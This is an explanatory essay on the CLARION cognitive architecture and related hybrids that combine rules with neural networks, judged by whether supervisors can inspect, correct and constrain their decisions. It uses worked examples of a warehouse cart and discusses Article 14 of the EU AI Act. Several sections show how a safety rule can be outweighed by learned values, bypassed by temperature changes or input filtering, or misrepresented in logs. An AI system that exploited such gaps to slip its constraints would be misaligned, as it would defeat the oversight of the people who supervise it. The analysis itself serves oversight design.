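# Explicit rules and neural networks in one architecture: CLARION, related hybrids, and the oversight of AI decisions

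## Rules, neural networks and three tests of oversight

Two long-established ways to give a computer knowledge are to write it down as rules and to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure adjusts. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system contains both rules and neural networks. CLARION (Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction On-line) is one of the older hybrids. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun and his research group have developed it since the 1990s as a model of the human mind. Its top level holds rules over labelled concepts, its bottom level holds neural networks, and both levels help choose what the system does next.

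Hybrids interest people who supervise AI because a person can read, dispute and rewrite a rule, but can do very little of this with a table of a million numbers. A supervisor may therefore hope to understand and control the whole system through its rules. Whether that hope is justified depends on how the rules and the network work together, which varies considerably between hybrids. Sun's group built CLARION to explain psychological data and did not report most of its consequences for supervision, which must be derived from the published equations.

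### One decision, made two ways

A hypothetical warehouse cart must either brake or drive on. An engineer could give it this rule: IF an obstacle is nearer than two metres AND the cart is moving faster than walking pace, THEN brake. This is a condition-action rule, or production. The program compares the sensor readings with the condition and, if both parts hold, recommends the action. The rule uses concepts a warehouse worker would use, and a worker who finds two metres too short can change it to three.

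A neural network reaches the same action by arithmetic. Connectionism is the research programme that models the mind with such networks. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes them as large sets of simple units. Each unit has a number, its activation, and each connection between units has another, its weight. One unit's influence on the next is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.

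Suppose the cart's network has two input units, one for the nearness of the obstacle (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and one for speed (0.5). Between input and output sit two "hidden" units:

- Hidden unit A has weights of 1.5 from nearness and −0.4 from speed, so its activation is 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0.
- Hidden unit B has weights of −1.0 and 2.0, which gives −1.0 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.5 = 0.2.
- The output unit for braking has weights of 0.9 from A and 0.5 from B, and comes to 1.0.
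- The output unit for driving on has weights of 0.2 and 1.0, and comes to 0.4.

The cart brakes. A real network would also pass each sum through a nonlinear function, but a common one, which only turns negative sums into zero, would change nothing here.

A training procedure adjusts these weights, either from sample inputs paired with the right outputs or, in reinforcement learning, from the rewards that follow the system's actions. In many reinforcement learning systems, the output numbers are Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking each action in the present state. The designer decides what the input and output units stand for and leaves the hidden units to training. In the cart, nearness raises unit A, speed lowers it slightly, and it feeds both actions, a quantity English has no word for. A patient reader can follow the sums for six units, but even the full set of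 sums for millions of units is not an explanation that a person could use.

Rules store concepts in what researchers call a localist way, with one labelled unit for each concept. A node marked "obstacle", for example, is active when the system registers an obstacle. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Smolensky gives the example of a network that turns English verbs into their past tense, in which the word "go" is a large pattern over sound features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". No single unit in that network stands for "go", and altering one unit changes a small part of how many verbs are represented.

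Smolensky therefore proposed that, in general, a complete, formal and precise description of such a network exists only at the level of its units. A description in everyday concepts will be incomplete, qualitative or only approximate. He offered this as the founding hypothesis of an approach whose scientific merits he expressly did not argue. Later work has made the weights less opaque than they were in 1988. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) mention tracing circuits inside a network and training replacement models as two methods for studying its internal computation. It is therefore safer to call the weights hard to read than unreadable. But if Smolensky was even roughly right, rules extracted from a trained network will usually misdescribe it in some cases, so it is worth measuring their fidelity, the share of cases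 in which the rules and the network give the same output.

The same article also describes the merits of rules. Knowledge in the form of rules is open to many people, different people can check whether a conclusion follows from it, and novices can apply it. Smolensky had in mind science, the laws of a nation and the procedures of an organisation. An overseer of an AI system wants knowledge with much the same merits.

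### Where the two levels come from

Psychologists distinguish explicit knowledge, which a person can put into words, from implicit knowledge, which shows only in what the person does. In *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*, Zhang (2026) counts facts and remembered events as explicit, and perceptual learning and practised skills as implicit. A cyclist, for example, can keep her balance without being able to say how. *The Symposium on the Synergy between Implicit and Explicit Learning Processes* lists the usual contrasts: implicit processes are fast, holistic, imprecise and inaccessible, while explicit processes are slow, precise and accessible.

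CLARION has rules at its top level and neural networks at its bottom level because, as Sun (2025) describes in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, explicit processing is largely symbolic and rule-based, while implicit processing is more associative. He calls the simple networks that CLARION has used at the bottom level "internally inaccessible" and considers this a similarity to human intuition.

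For a supervisor, though, "inaccessible" covers two situations. The cyclist cannot inspect her own knowledge. The engineer of a neural network can copy out every weight, edit it and run the network again, but he has no way to interpret the numbers. A good match between CLARION and human data is evidence about psychology, but not much evidence of how well the split serves someone who has to control a machine.

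CLARION is a cognitive architecture, which Sun defines as a general-purpose computational theory of the mind. Such a theory combines action, reasoning, memory, learning and motivation in one framework and runs as a program. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar (2022)* describes two better-known architectures in more practical terms, as computing infrastructure for building cognitive models and AI agents.

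ACT-R stores facts, such as 3 + 4 = 7, separately from procedures, which are condition-action rules. (ACT-R calls a stored fact a "chunk", but in CLARION a chunk is a labelled top-level node tied to the bottom-level features that define it.) Soar, as described in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026), works with objectives, problem spaces, states and operators, which are possible steps from one state to another. Wilson, Lynch and colleagues (2012) write in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, a tutorial from Sun's own group, that neither ACT-R nor Soar has a built-in split between implicit and explicit knowledge. They add that ACT-R does not directly capture bottom-up learning, in which explicit rules are formed from what a network has already learned to do. This is one side's view, and the software versions it covers are more than a decade old. Zhang, writing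 from outside the group, agrees that bottom-up learning is the fundamental difference from ACT-R, but adds that CLARION has simulated fewer human behaviours. Sun claims instead that CLARION accounts for a wider range of psychological data than any other architecture.

The two-level idea is older than CLARION. Smolensky distinguished a "conscious rule interpreter", which follows explicit instructions as a physics novice does, from an "intuitive processor", which handles perception, fluent speech and the expert's hunches. As people gain skill, the intuitive processor takes over from the interpreter. He hoped to show that rule-following itself could arise from a neural network.

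Sun's 1994 book, *Integrating Rules and Connectionism for Robust Commonsense Reasoning*, combines rules and neural networks in a system that Richard Cooper, in *Book Reviews*, describes as two coupled networks. One has a single node per concept, and the connections between its nodes encode rules. The other represents the same concepts by their features, and two-way links join each concept node to its features. Sun wanted to fix the brittleness of rule systems, which tend to fail when an input differs slightly from what the rule's author expected. In the warehouse, a rule about pallets would also apply, with reduced strength, to a crate, because pallets and crates share features. Sun's 1995 article *Robust Reasoning* developed this mixture of rules and similarity, and CLARION kept the two-level scheme and added the ability to learn actions.

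Cooper thought the coupled networks were promising but the book was oversold. He objected that Sun gave a node different meanings at different activation values so that a rule could refer to different individuals. For example, 0.41 might stand for John and 0.42 for Mary. Even though the node is in the labelled network, a reader needs a code table to know who it refers to.

### Inspect, correct, constrain

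The supervisor's hope breaks down into three tests, and a hybrid can pass one of them and fail the others.

Inspecting a system means checking whether what we read in it causes what it does. Suppose the cart brakes and its log shows the braking rule. The entry is accurate, since the rule's condition held. But the network had scored braking at 1.0 and driving on at 0.4, so it might have stopped the cart without the rule. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a stated reason is the one that produced the decision. A reason can be sensible, and even predict the action every time, without being faithful.

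The obvious check is to delete the rule and run the case again. If the cart now drives on, the rule mattered. If it still brakes, the result is harder to interpret, because the rule and the network may each have been enough to make it brake. The supervisor then needs to know how the system combines the recommendations of the two levels into one action, a procedure called level integration.

Marra and colleagues point to a further limit in systems where a network recognises symbols and explicit rules are then applied to them. An explanation drawn from the rules is faithful to the explicit computation but does not show how the network arrived at its symbols. If the cart's network labels a puddle as an obstacle, the trace "obstacle, therefore brake" accurately records how the rules were applied, but it does not cover the labelling, where the mistake occurred.

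Correction requires more, because a change to the readable part has to change behaviour, and the change has to last. If an engineer rewrites the braking rule, the network, which was trained under the old rule, may immediately outweigh the new one. Or the new rule may work at first, but the old behaviour may return within days as the cart keeps learning. Marra and colleagues describe users who correct an error in a reasoning trace and then, potentially, fine-tune the model so that it does not repeat the mistake on similar cases. Correcting the trace fixes only that output, because the weights do not change until the model is fine-tuned.

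The test of constraint is whether a rule can stop an action whatever value the network gives it. A rule that can do this has a veto, but many rules only adjust scores. Suppose the braking rule adds 0.5 to the score for braking, bringing it to 1.5. Braking wins while driving on scores 0.4, but if further training raises driving on to 2.0, braking loses and the cart moves. A veto would remove "drive on" from the options before the scores were compared. Marra and colleagues make the same distinction between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and penalties in training permit trade-offs and do not by themselves guarantee compliance on future inputs. In psychology, Sun cites Benjamin Libet's 1985 work for the similar idea that the explicit mind can block actions that implicit processes have begun.

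Even a rule with veto power gives only a conditional guarantee, because it acts on what the system perceives. If the network classifies a person as a shadow, a rule against driving towards people won't protect that person.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets related requirements for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output.

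The article matches the three tests only loosely. Its duty on interpretation concerns the output, and it mentions the available interpretation tools without requiring explanations to be faithful. Overriding or reversing an output deals with one decision, and the article does not require the correction to carry over to the next. A stop button comes closest to the test of constraint, but a person has to press it, while a veto works automatically. The article lets providers build oversight measures into a system before sale, and a veto could presumably count as one, but it does not prescribe rules, networks or any mixture of them.

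Article 14 does not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

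## CLARION: how two levels choose one action

CLARION has four subsystems, each with a top level and a bottom level. The action-centered subsystem decides what to do. The non-action-centered subsystem holds general knowledge and memories of past events, and draws inferences from them when the action-centered subsystem calls for it. The motivational subsystem computes the strength of drives, from thirst to curiosity, and the metacognitive subsystem sets goals and adjusts how the other parts work. In the action-centered subsystem, as Wilson and Lynch describe it in *Tutorial*, the rules generally lead from a state to an action, and the networks learn by trial and error which actions suit which states. An engineer who wanted to give the rules a veto would have to build it in this subsystem, at the point where the rules and networks meet.

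### Chunks and the links between levels

In CLARION, a rule's condition and action are both chunks. *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, a set of tutorial slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, defines a chunk as a collection of dimension-value pairs and gives the example table-1: (size, large) (color, white) (number-of-legs, 4). Each chunk has one node in the top level, and each of its pairs has one node in the bottom level. The condition of the warehouse cart's braking rule could be hazard-1: (distance, under-2-metres) (speed, above-walking-pace).

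These bottom-level nodes are the network's inputs and outputs, not its hidden units. A supervisor who looks up hazard-1 can therefore learn what triggers the rule, but nothing about how the network treats the same two readings. The pairs are also a better guide to the chunk than its name, which can be arbitrary. In *The Non-Action-Centered Subsystem*, Helie, Wilson and Sun let the program generate a random name if no outside source provides one.

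Helie and colleagues describe how activation travels both ways along the links in the non-action-centered subsystem. On the way down, an active chunk passes its strength to each of its feature nodes, and a feature that belongs to several active chunks takes the highest strength among them. On the way up, the network's result activates every chunk compatible with it. Each chunk then keeps the higher of the strengths it received from the rules and from the network. If the rules activate a "hazard" chunk to 0.4 and the network activates it to 0.9, the chunk ends up at 0.9, and someone reading a log of final strengths could not tell that the number came from the network.

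The printed condition of a rule can also mislead a reader, because the 2012 version of the tutorial by Wilson and colleagues allows partial matches. By default, a condition chunk's activation is the average of its features' activations, and the support for a rule is that activation multiplied by the rule's weight, which is normally 1. If the cart is close to an obstacle but moving slowly, one of the two features of hazard-1 is active and the braking rule gets a support of 0.5, whereas an engineer who had read the word AND in the rule would expect zero.

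### The decision cycle

Wilson and colleagues break each decision into eight steps:

1. The program observes the current state, which includes the sensor readings, the contents of working memory and the current goal.
2. The bottom level computes a Q-value for every possible action and picks one action by a weighted lottery.
3. The top level finds the rules that match the state and picks one of the actions they recommend, also by lottery.
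4. Level integration selects one level's choice or combines the two.
5. The program performs the action and observes the next state and any feedback.
6. If there is feedback, a learning procedure updates the network.
7. Another procedure creates, refines or deletes rules.
8. The cycle starts again.

The lotteries use the Boltzmann distribution, which turns scores into probabilities:

p(a) = e^(v(a)/τ) / Σ e^(v(b)/τ)

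Here v(a) is the score of action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the cart's network gives driving on a Q-value of 0.9 and braking 0.6. At a temperature of 0.01, the network picks driving on practically every time. At 0.4, it does so about 68% of the time. The formula leaves every action some chance of being picked, however low its score, which will matter for the veto.

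Rules compete with each other in step 3 before they compete with the network. In the slides, each rule is scored by its utility, which is its benefit minus a scaled measure of how long it takes to run. The benefit is (1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures), counted over past occasions when the rule matched. A rule with eight successes and two failures has a benefit of 0.75, and a new rule has 0.5. If a supervisor adds a safety rule that contradicts the rule with eight successes, and both take equally long to run, the older rule wins about 92% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. In the 2012 slides, the modeller can set utility to a constant, which removes the new rule's disadvantage.

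Rare use can also put a rule at a disadvantage. Each rule has a base-level activation, which rises with every use and then decays. By default, a use t time steps ago contributes 2/√t, so a rule that the cart applied four steps ago gets 1.0 from that use, while a rule whose only use was 10,000 steps ago gets 0.02. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the program can use this activation to filter out irrelevant rules before any further processing. Emergency rules go unused for longest, so with such a filter switched on, an emergency rule could be filtered out just when its condition finally holds, unless the engineer has given it a high starting value.

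The learning in step 6 is usually Q-learning. After each action, the program works out how far off its estimate was:

error = r + γ × max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)

The first term, r, is the immediate reward. The second is the highest Q-value available in the new state y, multiplied by a discount factor γ because later rewards count for less. The program adds these two terms and subtracts the old estimate for taking action a in state x. Say the cart drives on, an action with a Q-value of 0.6, and gets a reward of 0.2. If the best action in the new state has a Q-value of 0.8 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.2 + 0.72 − 0.6 = 0.32. Backpropagation, which traces the error back through the network's connections, then adjusts the weights so that the estimate will be higher next time. Where feedback is immediate, CLARION often uses a simplified version without the second term.

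The program sets the error to zero for every action it did not perform. So if a rule always stops the cart from driving on when it is near an obstacle, the network gets no direct feedback about that action there. An inflated Q-value of 0.9 can then persist as long as the rule holds.

### Letting one level decide

The simplest way to integrate the two levels is stochastic selection. At each step, the program randomly selects which source of knowledge will choose the action. The sources are the network and up to three sets of rules: those extracted from the network, those the program invented and tested independently, and fixed rules that came from outside or were there from the start.

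A modeller can fix in advance the probability that each level chooses the action. Sun and Naveh (2004), in *Simulating Organizational Decision-Making Using a Cognitively Realistic Agent Model*, did this for simulated organisations whose members had to classify aircraft, for example as hostile. Each member used its network with a probability of 0.75 and its rules with a probability of 0.25. When Sun and Naveh varied these probabilities, the organisations' performance changed significantly.

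The odds of choosing each source can also depend on its success rate, a method called probability matching. The program multiplies each source's success rate by a weighting parameter, then divides the result by the total for all sources. If one set of rules has a success rate of 0.6, a network has 0.9, and the weights are equal, the network decides 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9), or 60%, of the steps and the rules decide 40%.

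This kind of integration is the easiest to inspect. If the log records the result of each draw, a supervisor knows which level chose the action. An entry of "rules, hazard-1, brake" is a faithful explanation, because the network had no part in that choice. An entry of "network" is equally informative, because it means that the reason is not among the rules.

A rewritten rule takes full effect only when the program draws the rule's set and selects the rule from it. It has no immediate effect on other steps, so rewriting rules is a poor way to constrain the cart. Suppose the cart makes five decisions while it passes an obstacle. If the draws are independent, the chance that the rules make all five is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. The program would almost certainly make at least one of the decisions without using a rule such as "never drive on near an obstacle".

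Probability matching can make this worse over time, because "success" means whatever the feedback rewards. If the cart is rewarded for quick deliveries, driving on past obstacles counts as success until something goes wrong, and the network's share of the steps grows. The weighting parameters can counter this, but to hold the network to 1% of the steps at these success rates, an engineer would need to weight the rules about 150 times as heavily as the network.

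The number of rule sets also affects the network's share. If the engineer adds another set with a success rate of 0.6, that share falls from 60% to 43%, even though no source has become better or worse. A supervisor who saw the cart become more cautious after such a change might wrongly attribute this to the content of the new rules.

### Adding the levels together

Combination uses both levels at every step. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, used a weighted sum in a simulation of people learning to control a sugar factory. For each action, the program multiplied the rules' recommendation (0 or 1) by 0.2 and the network's Q-value by 0.8, then added the two products. It then applied the Boltzmann formula to the sums at a temperature of 0.01.

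With the same settings, the cart can override its own safety rule. Suppose that driving on near an obstacle is forbidden, and that the rule expresses this by recommending the permitted action, braking. The network has learned to value driving on more highly:

| Action | Rule | Q-value | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on (forbidden) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Brake (permitted) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

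The scores differ by 0.04, which is four times the temperature. The cart therefore drives on with probability 1 / (1 + e^−4), or about 98%, even though the rule against doing so is present, correct and active.

Slusarz and Sun did not work out when a rule loses, but it follows from their formula. A rule adds 0.2 to the score of the action it recommends. Q-values are weighted by 0.8, so the rule prevails only if the recommended action's Q-value is less than 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 below that of the best alternative. The low temperature makes this boundary sharp. The cart follows the rule 98% of the time when the gap is 0.20, but only 2% of the time when it is 0.30. A cart that follows a rule in testing could therefore stop following it after a little more training.

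The log of such a system cannot show which level acted, because both contributed to every score. If it records the two parts of each score separately, the supervisor can more usefully calculate how much the rule changed the odds, by removing the rule's 0.2 and repeating the calculation. In the example, braking had a probability of about 2% with the rule and practically none without it, so on the rare occasion when the cart did brake, the rule was responsible. If the network had also favoured braking, the same calculation would show that the rule made practically no difference.

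Partial matching weakens the rule further. The 2001 simulation had only all-or-nothing rules, but suppose an engineer combined its weights with the 2012 scheme. A rule with a support of 0.5 would then add only 0.1, and any difference in Q-values above 0.125 would outweigh it.

A supervisor can strengthen the rules by raising their weight. The outputs of CLARION's networks lie between 0 and 1, so an action backed by a fully supported rule always scores higher if the rules' weight exceeds the network's. There is still a small risk that the lottery selects a different action. With weights of 0.57 for the rules and 0.43 for the network, and a temperature of 0.01, a choice between two actions goes against the rule less than once in a million times, even in the worst case. For many purposes this would be as good as a veto, but it depends on the temperature staying low. Raising the rules' weight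 also weakens the network everywhere, including in the many situations where the network chooses better than the rules.

### Where a rule can veto

In the slides by Wilson and colleagues, positive conclusions from the top level add to the recommendations for an action, while negative conclusions "can veto actions in the bottom level". The slides give no equation for the veto, and the weighted sum of 2001 cannot represent one, because a rule's lowest possible contribution to an action in that sum is zero.

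Letting rules subtract from an action's score would not guarantee that the cart brakes. If the cart's rule took 0.2 off driving on, instead of adding 0.2 to braking, driving on would score 0.52 and braking 0.48. The difference is still 0.04, so the cart would still drive on 98% of the time. A larger penalty would make driving on less likely, but under the Boltzmann formula no finite penalty reduces its probability to zero. A real veto would remove "drive on" from the options before the random draw, so the cart would brake however highly the network valued driving on.

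The 2012 slides add another possibility, in which the network selects an action and the top-level rules verify it. This resembles a shield, a component that checks each proposed action against a formal rule. Either design would pass the test of constraint as long as the rules take part in every decision. Under stochastic selection they would not, because the network decides some steps alone, and a veto has no effect on those steps.

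With partial matching, an engineer who builds a veto must decide how much support a negative rule needs before it blocks an action. If the rule needs full support, a faulty speed sensor could disable it. If it needs only half, the rule may keep the cart from creeping past a parked pallet. The engineer must also decide what happens when the rules block every action on the list. The obvious default for a cart is to stop, but an aircraft in flight can't do that.

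A veto makes the log easier to read in one respect, since an entry such as "drive on, removed by hazard-1" shows what the rule did. The supervisor would also need the network's scores to find out whether the rule changed which action was chosen.

### Rectification and guidance

The two remaining kinds of integration send one level's result to the other. In bottom-up rectification, the top level receives the network's result and corrects it using explicit knowledge. In top-down guidance, the bottom level receives the result of the rules and uses it together with its own knowledge to choose an action. The slides give a weighted sum as one possible way to do either, and in the 2012 version both are forms of combination. If both used the same sum and the same weights, they would choose any given action equally often, and the break-even of 0.25 would apply to both. A supervisor therefore can't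 learn much from the label alone about how strongly a rule influences the choice of action.

Wilson and colleagues expect rectification mainly in reasoning, where the final outcome is explicit. They cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory and have no direct knowledge of its causes. Rectification could produce the same problem in a machine. Suppose the network chooses braking because of a reflection on the floor, and the top level accepts the result because hazard-1 also matches. The record then contains a sensible, readable conclusion, even though a reflection caused it. A supervisor can detect this only if the log also includes the inputs and the network's result from before the correction.

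Rectification could be a strong constraint, however, if the top level acts last and a rule can override any result from the network. If the top level only adds its share to a sum, the network's share can still outweigh the rule's.

The slides associate skilled performance with guidance, under which a rule is only advice. With a weighted sum, a supervisor can calculate how much the advice contributes to the choice of action. An engineer might instead feed the recommendation into the network as one more input, and training would then determine its influence. If following the recommendation brought no extra reward, that influence could fade to nothing, and rewriting the rule would change the advice but not the behaviour. A supervisor could see in the log what the top level had recommended, but not whether the recommendation had affected the action.

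### The setting behind the choice

All these calculations assume that the weights, probabilities and temperature stay at the values the engineer set, but in CLARION they can change. According to the introductory part of the tutorial by Wilson and colleagues, the metacognitive subsystem can select explicit processing, implicit processing or a combination, and can set the parameters for combining them. *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, by Wilson, Helie and Sun, adds that the subsystem controls the temperature, the network's learning rate and the thresholds for learning rules.

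Raising the temperature can make a forbidden action much more likely, even if the rules, the network and the weights stay the same. With weights of 0.57 and 0.43, the worst-case risk is below one in a million at a temperature of 0.01, 20% at 0.1 and 41% at 0.4.

The mix of levels changed in this way in a simulation by Wilson, Sun and Mathews (2010), in *A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias*. They modelled an experiment in which people briefly saw a black or a white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. The simulated agents had top-level rules that identified objects correctly by their features. Their networks had learned a bias, from training in which a black face came with a gun about 56% of the time. The program used stochastic selection, and the metacognitive subsystem set the probability of using the rules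 from the strength of a drive, x, that stood for anxiety:

probability of using the rules = −0.38x² + 0.2x + 0.58

The rules' share of decisions starts at 58%, rises to about 61% under mild anxiety and falls to 40% at the maximum. Half the agents were in a "private" condition and half expected to discuss their answers in public, which raised the drive more steeply. In the published curves, the rules make 58% of the decisions in private and 43% in public for the agents most prone to anxiety. After a black face, agents mistook a tool for a gun in 22.4% of private trials and 27% of public ones. The cause was the setting that determines how often the rules or the networks decide, so an auditor who compared only the two groups' rules and network training would not have found it.

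An auditor would also have to check which level the curve applies to. The slides on the metacognitive subsystem use a curve of the same shape for the probability of using the bottom level, while the 2010 simulation uses it for the top level. Under the slides' definition, strong anxiety would lead to more decisions based on the rules.

A person can shift the balance between explicit and implicit processing without meaning to. In *The Effects of Performance Motivation*, Brooks, Wilson and Sun (2012) simulated an air traffic control task in which some people had to reach a very hard target score and others only had to do their best. The people with the target scored lower. Brooks and colleagues attribute this to anxiety, which moved them towards explicit processing and hampered implicit learning. In a machine built on this model, a manager who raised a performance target would also change how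 much the safety rules count.

The same simulation shows that the rules may cover little of the task. Brooks and colleagues loaded three kinds of rule, stating that the agent could bring in a waiting aircraft, move one down or land one. None of them required landing into the wind or kept a second aircraft off an occupied runway. Giving the pre-loaded rules more weight would not have enforced these restrictions, but the agent could learn them from its rewards, which were low for incorrect moves and zero for a crash.

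The metacognitive subsystem also has two levels, and Wilson and colleagues write that its bottom level is mostly in effective control. So the number that determines how much weight the readable rules get may come from a neural network. In the 2010 simulation, that network had one input and one output, so anyone could plot its behaviour on a graph. A version that also took in the current state, the goal and a dozen drives would be much harder to check.

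This subsystem can also weaken a rule by filtering inputs. It can suppress an input before passing it on, and can send different inputs to different subsystems. If it suppressed the distance reading, hazard-1 would not fully match, and a veto that required a full match would not operate. The rule would still be in the rule store exactly as the supervisor wrote it.

A supervisor could look for all this in the monitoring buffer of CLARION's metacognitive subsystem, which stores the current state and goal, performance statistics and the parameters that the subsystem can change. To reconstruct a decision, the supervisor would need a copy of these values from the moment of choice, together with the inputs that passed the filter. An engineer could also fix the settings in advance, as Sun and Naveh did with the probability of using the network. The cart could then no longer rely more on its network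 when the network is doing better, but a rule would keep the weight it had when it was tested.

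## CLARION: how rules are extracted from the network and taught back to it

A CLARION system can start with no rules and form its own as it works. In most earlier models of skill learning, by contrast, a learner first received explicit instructions and then turned them into a skill through practice. Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998) objected in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* that people can learn complex skills without starting with much explicit knowledge. They cited a 1989 study by Stanley and colleagues, who found that people's explicit knowledge of a task lagged behind their skill at it.

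CLARION's extracted rules lag in the same way, because the network must succeed at something before the program can write a rule about it. A supervisor who reads only the rules will therefore learn of a new behaviour late, if at all. The procedure that writes and revises these rules, which Sun and his co-authors named the Rule-Extraction-Refinement algorithm, runs after every action.

### From one success to a rule

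The program first checks whether the action succeeded, using the same quantity that trains the network:

r + γ × max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) > threshold

As before, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and action a has moved the program from state x to state y. If the left side exceeds the threshold and no existing rule covers the step, the program writes a new rule. The rule's action is the one just performed, and its condition lists the exact value of every input.

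In the earlier example, the warehouse cart drove on and the left side came to 0.32. With a threshold of 0.1, the program would write a rule like "IF the obstacle is four metres away AND the speed is low AND the floor is dry AND the battery is half full, THEN drive on." The rule includes the battery because it was among the inputs, whether or not it mattered. The program can write a rule after a single success, even if that success was due to luck.

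The test can count failures against a good rule once the network's estimates have risen to match the rule's results, a side effect that Sun and his co-authors do not discuss. The left side of the test measures how much better the outcome was than the network had estimated. Suppose further training raises the Q-value of driving on from 0.6 to 0.92. The same action with the same result now gives 0.2 + 0.72 − 0.92 = 0, so it no longer counts as a success. For scoring existing rules, Sun and colleagues print a version of the test without the discount factor, but that gives only 0.08, which is still below the threshold. A modeller could lower the threshold. Where feedback is immediate, Wilson and colleagues offer a simpler test, r > threshold, which does not use the network's estimates.

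The network's mistakes can also become rules. Suppose the cart turns into a narrow aisle and gets no immediate reward. The network had valued this action at 0.5, and it values the best action in the aisle at 0.9, although the true figure is 0.1. The left side is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, so the program writes a rule recommending the aisle. With the true figure, the left side would have been 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.41, and the program would not have written the rule. The supervisor sees a clear recommendation that is based only on the network's error.

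A new rule can contradict the network it came from. The lottery sometimes selects braking when driving on has the higher Q-value. If braking then turns out well, the program writes a rule for it, even though the network may still give driving on the higher Q-value.

### Scoring a rule

The program keeps two counts for each rule. A positive match (PM) is an occasion when the condition held, the program performed the rule's action and the result was a success. A negative match (NM) is the same without the success. The program also keeps these counts for each slight variation of the condition, with one value added to or removed from one input. It then compares any two conditions, A and B, that recommend the same action. Sun and colleagues call the result the information gain:

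IG(A, B) = log₂[(PM(A) + 1) / (PM(A) + NM(A) + 2)] − log₂[(PM(B) + 1) / (PM(B) + NM(B) + 2)]

Each fraction is a cautious estimate of a success rate. Because of the added 1 and 2, a rule with a single success scores 2/3 instead of 100%. A gain of 1 means A's estimated success rate is twice B's, and a gain of 0 means they are equal.

To decide whether a rule is doing well, the program compares it with the match-all rule, which recommends the same action in every state. Suppose a rule has 8 positive and 2 negative matches, and the match-all rule has 30 of each. Their scores are 9/12 = 0.75 and 31/62 = 0.5, so the gain is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58. (The tutorial slides by Wilson and colleagues misprint the formula, with A's counts in both denominators. That version gives −1.78 for the same rule, so a programmer who copied it would treat a good rule as a failure.)

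A rule can have a high gain and still fail more often than it succeeds. Suppose a rule has 3 successes and 5 failures, for an action that has succeeded 9 times and failed 39 times overall. The scores are 4/10 and 10/50, and the gain is 1. This is higher than the gain of the rule that worked eight times out of ten, so a supervisor should look at the counts as well as the gain.

The counts don't record how bad a failure was, so a late delivery and a collision each add one negative match. At the end of each episode, such as a game or a delivery run, the program multiplies the counts by 0.9, so after 20 episodes a collision counts as 0.12 of a failure. This helps a system adapt to changing conditions, but it makes the counts a poor record of rare accidents, which a supervisor would need to log separately.

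### Expansion, shrinking and deletion

If a rule's gain over the match-all rule exceeds a set threshold, the program tries to expand the rule. It compares every version of the rule's condition that allows one more value for one input, and picks the one with the best record, as long as that record is at least as good as the current condition's. For example, "the speed is low" might become "the speed is low or medium". The program then resets the rule's counts to zero, so the record that justified the change is lost unless someone has saved it.

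The program deactivates any narrower rules that the expanded rule now covers and keeps them on what Sun and colleagues call a children list.

If the gain is below a second threshold and a narrower condition has a better record, the program shrinks the rule by removing one of an input's permitted values. It then resets the counts and reactivates any rules on the children list that the shrunken rule no longer covers. If the input has no permitted values left, the rule can never match again, so the program deletes it. Deleting a broad rule can therefore bring back narrower ones, so a supervisor who deletes one may not have removed the behaviour for good.

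A new rule allows only one value for each input, so removing any value makes it impossible to match. A condition with no matches scores 1/2 under the formula, so the program deletes a new rule only if the rule's own score falls below 1/2. One success and two failures, for example, give a score of 2/5. Even then, the program keeps the rule if its action does badly enough everywhere else.

Sun and colleagues point out that the network changes a little at a time, whereas the program changes a rule in one step after the counts have built up gradually. A printout of the rules can therefore be out of date one action later. An auditor would need a log of every change, including the counts just before it.

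### One rule in a sequence task

Wilson and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a task in which an X keeps appearing in one of four positions and the learner presses the matching button. Suppose the positions repeat in the order 1 2 3 2 3 4. The network receives the last five positions and predicts the next. When it first presses 4 correctly after 1 2 3 2 3, the program writes the rule 1 2 3 2 3 → 4.

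In the slides, expansion turns this into \* 2 3 2 3 → 4 and later into \* 2 \* 2 3 → 4, where a star stands for any position. Both rules are correct for this sequence. Each star takes three expansions because the program adds one value at a time.

The slides give no counts for this example, but the formula shows why the first star can appear. In this sequence, 2 3 2 3 always comes after a 1. If the program also allows a 2 in first place, the wider condition has the same record because the new case never occurs. The scores therefore tie, which is enough for the rule to expand. This is harmless in the button task. But if the cart has never driven on ice, a rule for driving on could expand from "the floor is dry" to "the floor is dry or icy" without any evidence about ice.

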